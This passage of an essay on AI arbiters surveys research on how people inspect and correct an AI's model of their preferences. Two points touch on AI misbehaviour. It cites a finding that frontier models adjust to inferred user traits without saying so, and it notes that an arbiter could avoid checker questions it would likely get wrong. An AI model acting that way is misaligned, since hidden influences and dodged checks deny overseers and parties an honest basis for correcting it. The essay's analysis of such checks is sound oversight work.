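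*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs the predicting model not to assume that the other model will answer correctly. Someone checking an arbiter must likewise predict what it would do with Ana's record, which may differ from what would be good for her. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs this kind of test with people as well as models, and compares their predictions before and after they see the explanations. The same comparison would suit an arbiter's display. Ana should be better at predicting how an edit would change her settlement after reading the display than before.

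An explanation can improve predictions on average and still leave out something important. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, but rarely mention doing so. If an arbiter gave Ana slightly less because she sounded poor, people could still predict most of its decisions from an explanation that left this out.

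Researchers have tested readable profiles most fully in recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Most of these systems represent a user as a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. Some newer ones write a short description of the user's tastes and base their recommendations on it, so the user can edit the text the system uses. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies found these recommendations about as accurate as those of existing systems, and sometimes better. Researchers are still checking how far this holds. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tries to reproduce, with openly available models, an earlier claim that profiles can predict ratings at least as well as a user's full review history.

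Users can also edit one part of a profile without changing the meaning of the rest. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) added and removed colours and clothing categories in the profiles of H&M shoppers. Two language models acting as judges rated the rest of the profile as unchanged in meaning in over 98 percent of cases for every type of edit. That result concerns only the text of the profile, and the recommendations can be harder to change. In *CLEAR* (2026), which connects an editable profile to a working recommender, interests reappeared after users had suppressed them. Demoting similar items as well reduced the problem. An arbiter could make the same mistake if Ana deleted an interest in Y but a related entry still earned her credit for it.

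How well people think a profile describes them may be a poor guide to how well it performs. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation that found only a weak correlation between how representative users thought their profile was and how good the recommendations based on it were. So Ana's agreement that a profile "sounds like me" can't replace the recomputation and editing tests.

### Reading a chatbot's hidden model of its user

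A chatbot's answers may also depend on guesses about its user that are not written down anywhere. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried to read those guesses directly, because they considered language models highly unreliable at explaining their own output. They recorded the internal activity of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model, and built probes, which are simple classifiers, to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from it. They trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users with assigned attributes. On conversations held back from training, the probes identified the assigned attribute 94 to 98 percent of the time.

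The dashboard displayed these estimates beside the chat and let users change them. Setting an attribute altered the model's internal activity, which changed its answers. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, a chatbot that had suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii said there were no direct flights. To test this more systematically, the researchers asked 30 questions per attribute under opposite settings and had GPT-4 match each answer to its setting. GPT-4 was right 93 to 100 percent of the time.

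Nineteen people then used the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Some of the errors were informative. One man saw that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, which explained why it kept suggesting dresses. The dashboard had apparently shown the estimate the chatbot was using, as a faithful display should, even though that estimate was wrong.

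The dashboard, though, used one set of probes to read attributes and another to change them. Chen and colleagues trained the second set because earlier work by others had found that the most accurate way to read an attribute is not the most effective way to change it. In their own tests, the control probes changed the chatbot's answers more reliably than the reading probes did, but were slightly less accurate at reading. A party using a similar display would see an estimate from one set of probes and make corrections through the other.

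Later work has made the probes' accuracy less impressive. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on only the text of the same role-played conversations, and it scored 92 to 98 percent, about as well as the probes. The role-players had written the attributes into what they said, so a probe could succeed even if the chatbot had no internal model of its user. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out such a model. His analysis does not cover the editing experiments, which are better evidence that something inside the chatbot affects its answers.

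Holmov and colleagues use a single representation both to read a model's beliefs about a user and to edit them. They compress the model's internal state after a conversation into 128 numbers, insert those numbers into a second copy of the model that has not seen the conversation, and train the compression until the copy gives the same answers about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing this representation changed the targeted belief 78 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the same kind of edit on the uncompressed state. But the edits also changed an average of 37 percent of the model's answers about the user's other attributes. If an arbiter had side effects that large, it might lower Ana's fallback when she corrected her weight on X.

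These experiments used small models and mostly tested broad attributes of a person, such as age or education. An arbiter needs to know how much of one thing would make up for a party's loss of another, and nobody in this line of work has tried to read or edit that. For now, an explicit table that feeds a formula is a much better basis for a binding settlement.

### If the model is too complex to show

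A far more capable arbiter might learn from thousands of Ana's past decisions and model her preferences in a way that no table could capture and she couldn't follow. Limiting it to a short table could make its settlements worse, but a short summary of its full model would leave out much of what determined the settlement.

Showing Ana predicted choices avoids this problem, because she can tell whether she would take one package over another without understanding the model. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in a Singapore study of an AI proxy for advance care planning, in which people record the medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Fifteen participants told the GPT-4o-based system which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept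 for a longer life. They then read five illness scenarios and decided whether they would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. They saw the system's recommendation and its reasons only after answering.

Participants said they agreed with the system in 65 of 75 cases (87 percent), but their own first answers had matched its recommendation in only 56 (75 percent). In the other nine cases of agreement, they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the system's reasoning. The explanation may have helped them think, or it may have led them to give up what they wanted. An arbiter should therefore record a party's choice before it reveals its prediction, as this study did, and treat any later agreement as separate evidence.

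Even the 56 matches are weak evidence of how well the system modeled each person's preferences. Based on the choices that Sim and colleagues print, a system that predicted the most common answer to each scenario for everyone would have made 53 matches. That comparison uses hindsight, but it shows that a correct prediction is good evidence about Ana's record only if people with different preferences would have answered differently.

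The disagreements were useful because participants could say what they thought the system had overlooked, and they named matters such as family feelings and financial burden. A party might raise an issue like Ana's Monday deadline in the same way, whereas a bare yes or no would not reveal it. Participants could revise their stated preferences between scenarios, but they could not edit the system's reasoning. The setting also differs from arbitration because the choices were hypothetical and there was no opposing party.

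Checking choices becomes harder as a dispute grows. Ten issues with three possible outcomes each make 59,049 packages, and Ana can compare only a few of them. Even if she agrees with 30 predictions chosen at random, the arbiter could still be wrong about one choice in ten, at the 95 percent confidence level. Questions about packages close to the proposed settlement would be more useful than random ones. Someone other than the arbiter should choose at least some of the questions, because it could otherwise avoid those it was likely to get wrong.

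The predictions might also come from a different process than the settlement did, but a checker can test for this without looking inside the arbiter. Suppose the arbiter gives Ana five sixths of Y and Ben everything else. The checker asks it to predict whether each would prefer a deal that gives Ana three quarters of X and Ben a quarter of X and all of Y. On their true weights both would, since Ana would go from 25 points to 52.5 and Ben from 50 to 70. If the arbiter predicts both answers correctly, its own predictions show that both parties prefer another deal to the one it chose. The Nash rule never chooses such a settlement, so the predictions Ana is checking can't have produced her settlement.

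## Whether people check the model and notice its errors

Even a faithful display helps Ana only if she acts on it. The record that gives her weights on X and Y as 35 and 65, when they are really 70 and 30, leaves her with 25 points instead of 70, and she could correct it in one sentence. But she may never open the record, may read it and miss the mistake, or may notice the mistake and let it stand because the arbiter seems competent. In each case the arbiter receives no correction, which is also what happens when the record is right. A reminder might help someone who hasn't looked, but it won't help someone who has read a wrong record and found it convincing.

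### People who never look

The nearest thing to a field test is Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate political, social and ethical questions for their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site works and what its users did. An agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a free-text memory. On a schedule the user sets, it joins discussions for which it judges that memory sufficient, writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a group position. A voting rule picks the winner. Users can edit the memory, the opinions, the rankings and any statement their agent wrote, and the site then recomputes the group's position.

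Habermolt has most of what an arbiter would need to let people inspect and correct its model of their preferences, although its results are not binding. Of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

Low and colleagues tried to prompt people to check their agents. Each week, the site emails users one of their agent's recent actions to review. A language model compares the actions with the agent's memory and picks the one it judges most likely to misrepresent the user. This is a sensible use of a busy person's attention, but it can't catch an error in the memory itself, because an action based on a wrong memory will match that memory.

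The 8 in 91 counts only users who made revisions, so some of the other 83 may have looked and been content. But there is some reason to think they had things to correct. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a measure that reaches 1 for identical texts. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for those written after the agent had interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, and agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. The most likely explanation is that agents were filling gaps with the language model's usual view. But only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people may have asked for interviews on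 subjects where they held unusual views.

The few users who complained about an opinion had specific objections. Low and colleagues found 12 such exchanges, roughly half of them after a one-off email pointing users to risky items. Some users softened claims that were too strong, for instance by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others added a consideration that the agent had left out, and one couldn't understand the agent's expert prose. Nine exchanges ended with a saved revision. In one of the three that didn't, the user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded this in its rewrite but kept the disputed conclusion, and the user gave up.

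When a user's correction did reach the memory, it changed what the agent wrote afterward but not what it had already written in similar discussions. The user would have to find and fix each of those earlier opinions by hand, so the more the agent had written, the more work this would take. An arbiter that reuses Ana's record in later disputes has the same problem, unlike one that computes a single settlement from a single record.

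Habermolt also couldn't distinguish users who edited an opinion because it misrepresented them from users who had changed their minds. Low and colleagues suggest asking users when they edit. The answer would matter to an arbiter too, because if it recorded Ana's view of X wrongly, it may have made other mistakes about her, whereas a change of mind about X gives no reason to doubt the rest of the record.

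Parties to a binding settlement have more reason to check the arbiter's record of their preferences than people whose agents debate policy on a website. The arbiter could refuse to make a settlement final until each party had answered questions about the record. That would get parties to open it, but they might not read it, just as people click through contracts they haven't read.

### People who look and don't notice

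In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in Britain inspect their AI agents about as thoroughly as a party could hope to. Each participant answered a survey about their values, personality, home and finances, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a short description of that person. In an interview scheduled for an hour, participants corrected and added to their descriptions. They then answered three questions about household energy, such as whether poorer customers should get a cheaper tariff, and compared their answers with their agent's. If the answers clearly differed, the participant's comments were added to the description and the agent answered again.

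Participants readily supplied missing facts. One wanted the agent to know about a health condition, because otherwise it might advise turning the heating down. An outside offer or a deadline is the same kind of fact, so a party who reads its record might mention one too. Participants corrected existing descriptions less often, and their corrections often toned down flattering ones.

Afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. In the same survey, Fell asked the participants about five new energy scenarios, and he had the agents answer the same questions separately. The agents' answers matched some participants' well and others' hardly at all. People sometimes chose the neutral option, but the agents never did, and the agents were more likely to strongly support or oppose a proposal.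 On a numerical question, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale.

One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. People worried about needing the car in a hurry. The agents' descriptions contained nothing specific about cars, and their answers focused on the benefits to the grid.

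No participant could have seen this pattern, because each saw only one agent. The agents did best on questions where people mostly agreed, which is also where a personal description matters least. Fell suspects the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept a general description as specific to themselves, along with a fondness for things they helped make. Participants had also seen their agents perform mainly on the scenarios used to correct them, so most had watched their agent eventually get the answers right.

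Fell ran no statistical tests and presents the results as patterns among 12 people, not as estimates for anyone else. All the agents used the same model. Most people have no settled views on household energy, and participants might have answered differently a week later, so their answers to the new scenarios aren't a stable standard for judging the agents. Someone in a dispute over their own home would probably have firmer preferences. Even so, careful inspection left people very confident in agents that often answered the next few questions differently than they did.

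Ana might be able to skip the record and judge by the settlement. In Project Deal, the staff marketplace described earlier, Anthropic secretly tested whether people can do that. It ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and paid $2.45 less when buying, while the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku one.

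The employees then rated how fair the deals were, from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage.

That may be right, but the averages alone are weak support for it. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku agent's bad purchases and bad sales would cancel out in the average. The employees also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher. Some may have noticed a difference, but the split could easily be chance (p = .345). The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic's staff, trading mostly cheap items.

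Project Deal tests whether people can tell a poor deal from a good one, not whether they notice a wrong record, because the weaker agents worked from the same interviews as the stronger ones and only bargained worse. Anthropic also showed people the results of all four runs, which made poor deals easier to spot than they would be in arbitration, where Ana would see only one settlement. Five sixths of Y would disappoint her, but she might attribute that to Ben's strong position.

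### People who accept what the record says about them

Some of Fell's participants saw that the agent's answer differed from their own and preferred the agent's. One had opposed automatic control of household appliances. He realised when he read the agent's answer that he objected only to other people controlling them, which seems to have clarified his view. Another had wanted a cheaper tariff for poorer households to depend on the time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it would be for such households to shift their use, and the participant decided that this was what they had wanted all along. Perhaps the agent helped them think, or perhaps they liked the kinder version of themselves. In either case, once a party adopts the position in the record, it no longer has a difference to correct.

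People will even defend answers they never gave. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

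People noticed only 46 of 354 face swaps (13 percent) at the time. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to at most 26 percent. People were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped faces as confident and detailed as those for real choices, and some people cited features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness.

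A survey of moral opinions is closer to an arbiter's record than a preference for a face is, because the face matters little. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place, and asked people to read out and explain their answers. Someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email would now appear to support it. People corrected 47 percent of the reversals, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

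People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed 31 percent of the reversals where their original answer was at the very end of the scale. So if Ana strongly prefers X, she is more likely to notice that the record reverses her preference, but she could still miss it.

Detection rates vary widely between experiments. People detected 40.5 percent of 264 alterations in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, they corrected 61 percent of 161 alterations, although 72 percent of participants missed at least one of their three. In two experiments on political opinions in *Depolarizing American voters*, the rates were 12 and 41 percent. The lower rate came from a paper survey altered by a magic trick. The study suggests that people took the answers to be theirs because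 they had no reason to think answers on paper could change. If that is right, parties should notice more errors when the arbiter tells them plainly that an AI wrote the record and may have got it wrong than when it introduces the record as "your stated preferences".

Having more at stake may not make people much better at noticing errors. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 11 percent of changes at the time if the choice concerned them closely and about 10 percent if it didn't. When asked later, more than half in both conditions said they had noticed. But no experiment of this kind has involved anything like a binding settlement.

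That gap between what people report at the time and what they report afterwards is central to a dispute about the whole effect. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) argues that people often notice the swap but keep quiet, perhaps because they don't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating or don't care enough to object. The study measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, as they chose between pictures on a computer. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they said anything, and afterwards they often identified swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Some of the comparisons involve very few people, including one group of 11. In a political survey in Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017) found that people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when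 they didn't detect the change.

*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that people who accept swaps aren't merely being polite. Its 80 participants could reject a swap without accusing anyone by pressing an on-screen button that read "I actually prefer the other face", but they still accepted 77 percent of swaps. Some may have noticed and been indifferent, since two faces can be about equally attractive, but embarrassment alone seems unlikely to explain so high a figure.

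Both probably happen. An arbiter can reduce silence by making it easy to object. For example, it could ask Ana which entry in her record is least accurate. Wording the question this way takes for granted that something is wrong, so she can answer without accusing anyone. If she hasn't noticed an error, the question at least prompts her to go back and compare the entries.

Vogel and colleagues also found the opposite error. In some trials the software dragged the person's cursor to the wrong side of the screen but then displayed the face they had wanted. People rejected that face 59 percent of the time, with high confidence. A party that distrusts the process might similarly "correct" an accurate entry in good faith, so an arbiter can't assume every honest correction makes the model more accurate.

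### Whether the power to revise improves the result

The closest experiment gives no clear support for the idea that people get better outcomes when they can change what an AI does for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so players could gain by trading. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An Advisor proposed a move that the player could accept or change. A Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. The same language model powered all three, and players could always ignore it and play by hand.

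When asked which they would want in another game, 44 percent of players chose the Advisor and 19 percent the Delegate, although groups with access to the Delegate captured more of the possible gains. Groups without AI, from an earlier study, had captured 53.7 percent. Access to the Delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, the Coach by 2.6 and the Advisor by 0.6. Only the Delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = .033), but not after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = .10). The tests compared each kind of help only with no AI, so they don't establish that the Delegate beat the Advisor.

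Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". Players changed 29 percent of the proposals they requested from the Advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5 percent changed their own proposal after hearing from the Coach. The trade data only partly fit this explanation. Accepted proposals from the Advisor were about as numerous as those from the Delegate and created nearly as much value (3.20 against 3.29 per trade). Most of the difference between the Advisor and Delegate games came from proposals that players made by hand, which were better in the Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate's offers improved the market for everyone, but they concede that stronger bargainers may have chosen to play by hand in those games.

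Time pressure also put the Advisor and the Coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI used about ten of them. Someone reviewing a settlement could spend days on it.

More importantly, the game gave each player an exact value for every colour, so the AI had no preferences to infer and people had no errors in a preference model to correct. They could revise only the bargaining, which the AI did better than they did. In a dispute, Ana knows more than the arbiter about her deadline and her outside offer, but the arbiter is better at finding trades. The experiment therefore gives some reason to let her change the record while leaving the search for a settlement to the arbiter, and no reason to stop her from changing it.

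### Checks that don't rely on a party's impression

An arbiter can test the record by asking Ana to make some new choices and checking whether the record predicted them, rather than asking her whether it looks right. The arbiter finalizes its predictions first, and Ana answers without seeing them or the provisional settlement. Fell's follow-up survey worked this way. People and agents answered the same new scenarios separately, and their answers showed differences that an hour of joint review had not revealed.

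People sometimes contradict themselves, so one wrong prediction proves little. Suppose an accurate record predicts each of Ana's choices 85 percent of the time, which is about how well the Wharton students' own scores predicted theirs. The arbiter asks her five questions to which her recorded weights and her true ones give opposite answers, such as whether she would take five sixths of Y or three quarters of X. It treats the record as suspect if three or more answers go against it. If her slips are independent of one another, the chance that an accurate record fails this test is

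$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.15^{k}\,0.85^{5-k}\approx 0.027$$

The chance that the reversed record passes is the same, so five well-chosen questions would lead to the wrong verdict less than 3 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a single question. The arbiter doesn't know Ana's true weights, so it has to choose questions that would reveal the most worrying errors. A reversed order is much easier to detect than a weight that is off by ten points.

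The arbiter can also test whether Ana's record predicts her choices better than someone else's does. Her wrong record of 35 and 65 is close to Ben's weights of 40 and 60, and the two give the same answer to most questions. If Ben's record predicts her choices as well as her own does, hers contains little that is particular to her. This test guards against misleadingly high scores like those Fell's agents got on questions where nearly everyone agreed.

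Before anyone relies on parties to find errors, the designers could test how well people find them by planting known errors in volunteers' records and counting how many the volunteers catch. Suppose volunteers catch 40 percent of the planted errors and also correct four real ones. If real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones, the records contained roughly ten real errors (4 ÷ 0.4), and about six remain. Planting errors in a live dispute would be a bad idea, because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that some parties would accept them as their own preferences.

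Confidence ratings take less effort to collect. The Argentine result suggests that a party asked to rate each entry may report less confidence in the wrong ones, even if it never objects to them. The arbiter could then ask its fresh questions about the entries with low ratings.

Some errors show up only when results from many parties are compared. Fell could see that the agents leaned towards slower car charging because he had 12 pairs of answers side by side. An auditor would compare the arbiter's predictions with new choices that parties make in many disputes, looking for mistakes that run mostly in one direction. If the arbiter regularly underrates how much tenants care about staying in their homes, each tenant might see only a slightly odd number in an otherwise reasonable record.

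## How a correction is made, answered and put into effect

Suppose Ana notices that the arbiter recorded her weights as 35 for X and 65 for Y instead of 70 and 30. Whether that helps her depends on the correction procedure. Its designers must decide when she sees the record, which entries she may challenge, and what she must offer in support. They must also decide whether Ben may answer her, who rules if he disagrees, how much of the settlement the arbiter recalculates, and when the result becomes final.

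These choices affect one another. If Ana sees her record before the arbiter has computed anything, Ben has no provisional settlement to lose and may not bother to answer. If she sees it afterwards, her correction changes a result he has already read. Several procedures already in use make these choices for something similar to a preference model, and they differ most clearly in when the parties get to speak.

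### Checking a summary before there is a result

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). (The ICDR is its international division.) No major arbitral institution had previously used an AI tool to generate awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025). The association trained the AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards. At first it took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without witnesses. It now takes commercial disputes of the same kind, and both parties must opt in. In July 2026 the platform accepted only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California, according to the association's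 *Release Notes*.

American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the timetable. Once the other side has agreed to take part, the claimant has ten business days to submit its arguments and evidence. The respondent then has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten to reply. The next steps appear in American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the service's main page:

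1. The AI summarises each party's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the party confirms or edits the summary.
2. The AI writes summaries of the whole case, including a timeline and the key issues. The parties can comment on these, and their comments go to a human arbitrator.
3. The human arbitrator reviews the key issues, and the AI analyses them and drafts an award. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft.
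4. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and issues the award.

Under the rules, the award is due within five business days of the end of the feedback stage. A party then has ten business days to ask for a correction, but only of a clerical, typographical or calculation error. The other party has ten business days to respond. The arbitrator can't reopen the decision itself.

Parties often feel that the judge or arbitrator didn't properly understand their evidence or arguments, and Mayer Brown presents the review of summaries as a check on that. This is close to showing Ana her preference model, but the AI Arbitrator models claims rather than preferences. A builder claiming $40,000 for extra concrete can compare the summary with its own brief, while Ana may have no document that states her weight on X. The AI Arbitrator also applies the law to the claims and doesn't look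 for a trade, so a party can lose everything even if its summary is perfectly accurate.

The July release notes list some faults that parties could catch. The platform sometimes wrongly indicated that a claimant had filed no position statement, and sometimes failed to show the case summary. The association asked users who saw these faults to get in touch so that it could confirm that the arbitrator had the material. The parties have no chance to look for mistakes in the analysis of the key issues, which would be harder to notice than a missing position statement and probably more damaging.

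That leaves the human arbitrator to catch the error. In *AI Arbitration*, legal writer Gorer (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, and thinks arbitrators could drift from reasoning about a case to approving a draft. The American Arbitration Association says in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that the human arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting any deficiency before issuing the award. It also reports that cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less. Neither figure measures how often a party's feedback changes an award, which would be more useful here.

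### Criticising a draft

There is better evidence on what happens when people comment on a draft. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups wrote opinions on political questions and then criticised a draft, as in the discussions that Jarrett and colleagues used. One language model wrote candidate statements for the group, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used the predicted rankings to choose one. This resembles an arbiter's simulated bargain, except that the resulting statement of opinion is not binding.

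The members ranked the initial statements themselves, and each privately criticised the winner. The machine used the criticisms to write revised statements, which the members also ranked. They then chose between the top-ranked initial statement and the top-ranked revised one. In three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, they preferred the revised statement 68, 64 and 66 percent of the time.

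People might have liked the later statement simply because they had worked on it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which received the criticisms. The groups ranked that version's statements higher, even after the researchers accounted for length, so the content of the criticisms improved the result in the participants' judgement. In about a third of the final choices, however, people preferred the statement from before the criticism.

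*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up discussion of the system, reports that the initial statements weighed majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while those revised after the critique round gave minority views more than their share. Perhaps the minority had more to correct in the first draft. But a language model may also give ground to whoever objects, which would reward complaining in a settlement. If a fixed formula computes the settlement, an objection can affect it only by changing an entry in the record.

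The participants in these groups had no direct contact, so they couldn't answer each other's criticism. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also notes this limit. It matters less for a group statement, since everyone ranked the revisions afterwards. But Ben would have no vote on a binding settlement, so he needs another way to respond to Ana's correction.

### Draft rulings between governments and investors

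The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used a review of this kind in disputes between governments since 1995. Under Article 15 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, the panel hearing the case first sends both governments the part of its draft report that describes the facts and arguments, and takes their comments. It then sends them an interim report that includes its findings and conclusions. Either government may ask the panel to review "precise aspects" of this report, and may demand a meeting about them. If neither comments, the interim report becomes the final one. Otherwise, the final report must discuss the arguments made at this stage, so anyone can read what each side asked for and how the panel responded.

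Most of the changes that panels record in these discussions concern facts, quotations and wording, and they rarely reverse a conclusion. That may be because the conclusions were sound, or because the people who rule on the objections also wrote the draft. Without a comparison like the one in the Habermas Machine experiment, we can't tell from the reports which explanation is right.

The 2012 US Model Bilateral Investment Treaty is a template for agreements that let foreign investors bring claims against a government. Under Article 28, if either side asks, the tribunal must send the parties its proposed decision on liability before issuing it. The parties then have 60 days to comment on any aspect of it, and the tribunal must issue its decision within 45 days after that. The drafts normally stay confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what the comments changed.

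| Procedure | What a party reviews | Can the other side answer the objection? | Who decides on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator | Summaries of claims and evidence, before any draft award | The rules set no stage for replies | Human arbitrator |
| Habermas Machine | The group's draft statement | No | The AI, followed by a vote of the group |
| WTO interim review | Draft facts, then the full draft report | Panels usually allow it | The panel that wrote the draft |
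| US model treaty | Proposed decision on liability | Both sides may comment on the draft, with no separate reply stage | The tribunal that wrote the draft |

The WTO's two steps would suit an AI arbiter well. Ana could check her record before the arbiter computes anything, when nobody knows who will gain from fixing an error. She could then review a provisional settlement for errors that show up only in the result, such as an award of X for delivery next month when she needs it on Monday. Early corrections are also preferable for strategic reasons, since a party that has seen a result knows better which false correction would improve it.

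### A mistake, a change of mind and a complaint about the result

Ana might ask to raise her weight on X from 35 to 70 because the arbiter got it wrong, or because she has just taken a job that requires X. The new number is the same either way, but only a mistake casts doubt on the rest of the record, so the two requests need different follow-up.

When a party corrects a mistake the arbiter made, the arbiter should find every other entry that relied on the same answer and ask her about those too. If it misunderstood how much she wanted X, it may also have concluded that she was in no hurry to get it. If the entry was right but her circumstances have changed, such as when she gets a new job, the arbiter only needs to ask about things the change could have affected, such as dates and her fallback if there is no agreement.

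A change of mind may also be unfair to Ben. There is a good case for using what Ana wants now, because she will have to live with the settlement. But if Ben turned down another buyer because he had seen a provisional settlement, her change of mind leaves him worse off. The arbiter could set a date after which it accepts corrections of mistakes but not new preferences, or make a party that changes its mind late compensate the other for losses from relying on the earlier record.

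Deliberation can produce such changes. Tessler and colleagues found that people's stated positions moved closer together after AI-mediated discussion, but not when they only read one another's opinions. An arbiter that explains its reasoning may also change the preferences it is asking about, so parties will sometimes honestly correct parts of its model that were accurate an hour earlier.

A party may object to the result even when nobody's record contains an error. With every weight right, the Nash rule gives Ana 70 points and Ben 60, and Ben may reasonably think that they should gain equally, as they would under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If he can only submit a form for correcting his weights, he has a reason to misstate them to make that point. A separate place for complaints about the rule would keep those complaints out of the record. If the parties agreed to the rule beforehand, such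 a complaint probably shouldn't change their own settlement, though the operator might reconsider the rule for later cases.

People raise this kind of complaint when they get the chance. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, studied how people appeal against an algorithm's decision to remove content from social media. Participants contested the decision, the purpose of moderating content, and any use of automation.

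The arbiter can't always tell which kind of request it has received, and a party may not be sure either. It helps to ask the party, as Low and colleagues suggest for Habermolt. Ana could say whether the entry was wrong when the arbiter recorded it, has since become wrong, or is right but leads to an unfair outcome. Her answer determines who should handle the request and what else needs checking.

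### Supporting a correction and answering it

The evidence Ana should give depends on the entry. She can back up a claimed outside offer with a letter, and a Monday deadline with an employment contract. Nothing comparable proves that X is worth 70 to her. The arbiter could ask her to choose between new packages, but her choices measure her preferences only if she answers honestly. For weights, her own word is usually the best evidence, so it makes sense to accept it unless her other answers contradict it.

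Courts and arbitrators often limit what a party may add at this stage. The AI Arbitrator and its human colleague consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. In a 2002 case about sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body held that interim review is not the time to introduce new evidence. These limits make sense where each party prepared its own case and could have included the material earlier. But an AI arbiter chooses the questions, so a party may leave something out only because it wasn't asked about it. If Ana could comment on the delivery date only by citing something already on file, she couldn't make the correction she most needs to make.

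Ben should hear about a correction that affects him. He can't observe Ana's preferences directly, but he may know relevant facts, such as that her outside offer expired last week. His answer needs careful reading because he has a stake in the outcome. He gains when the arbiter corrects Ana's reversed weights and loses when it adds an outside offer it had missed, so his decision to object may depend more on whether the correction helps him than on whether Ana is right.

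Many disputes over corrections don't need a ruling at all. With both parties' weights recorded correctly, Ana's fallback makes no difference to the division until it passes 40. Above that, if $d$ is her fallback, the share of Y that moves to her is

$$t=\frac{d-40}{60}$$

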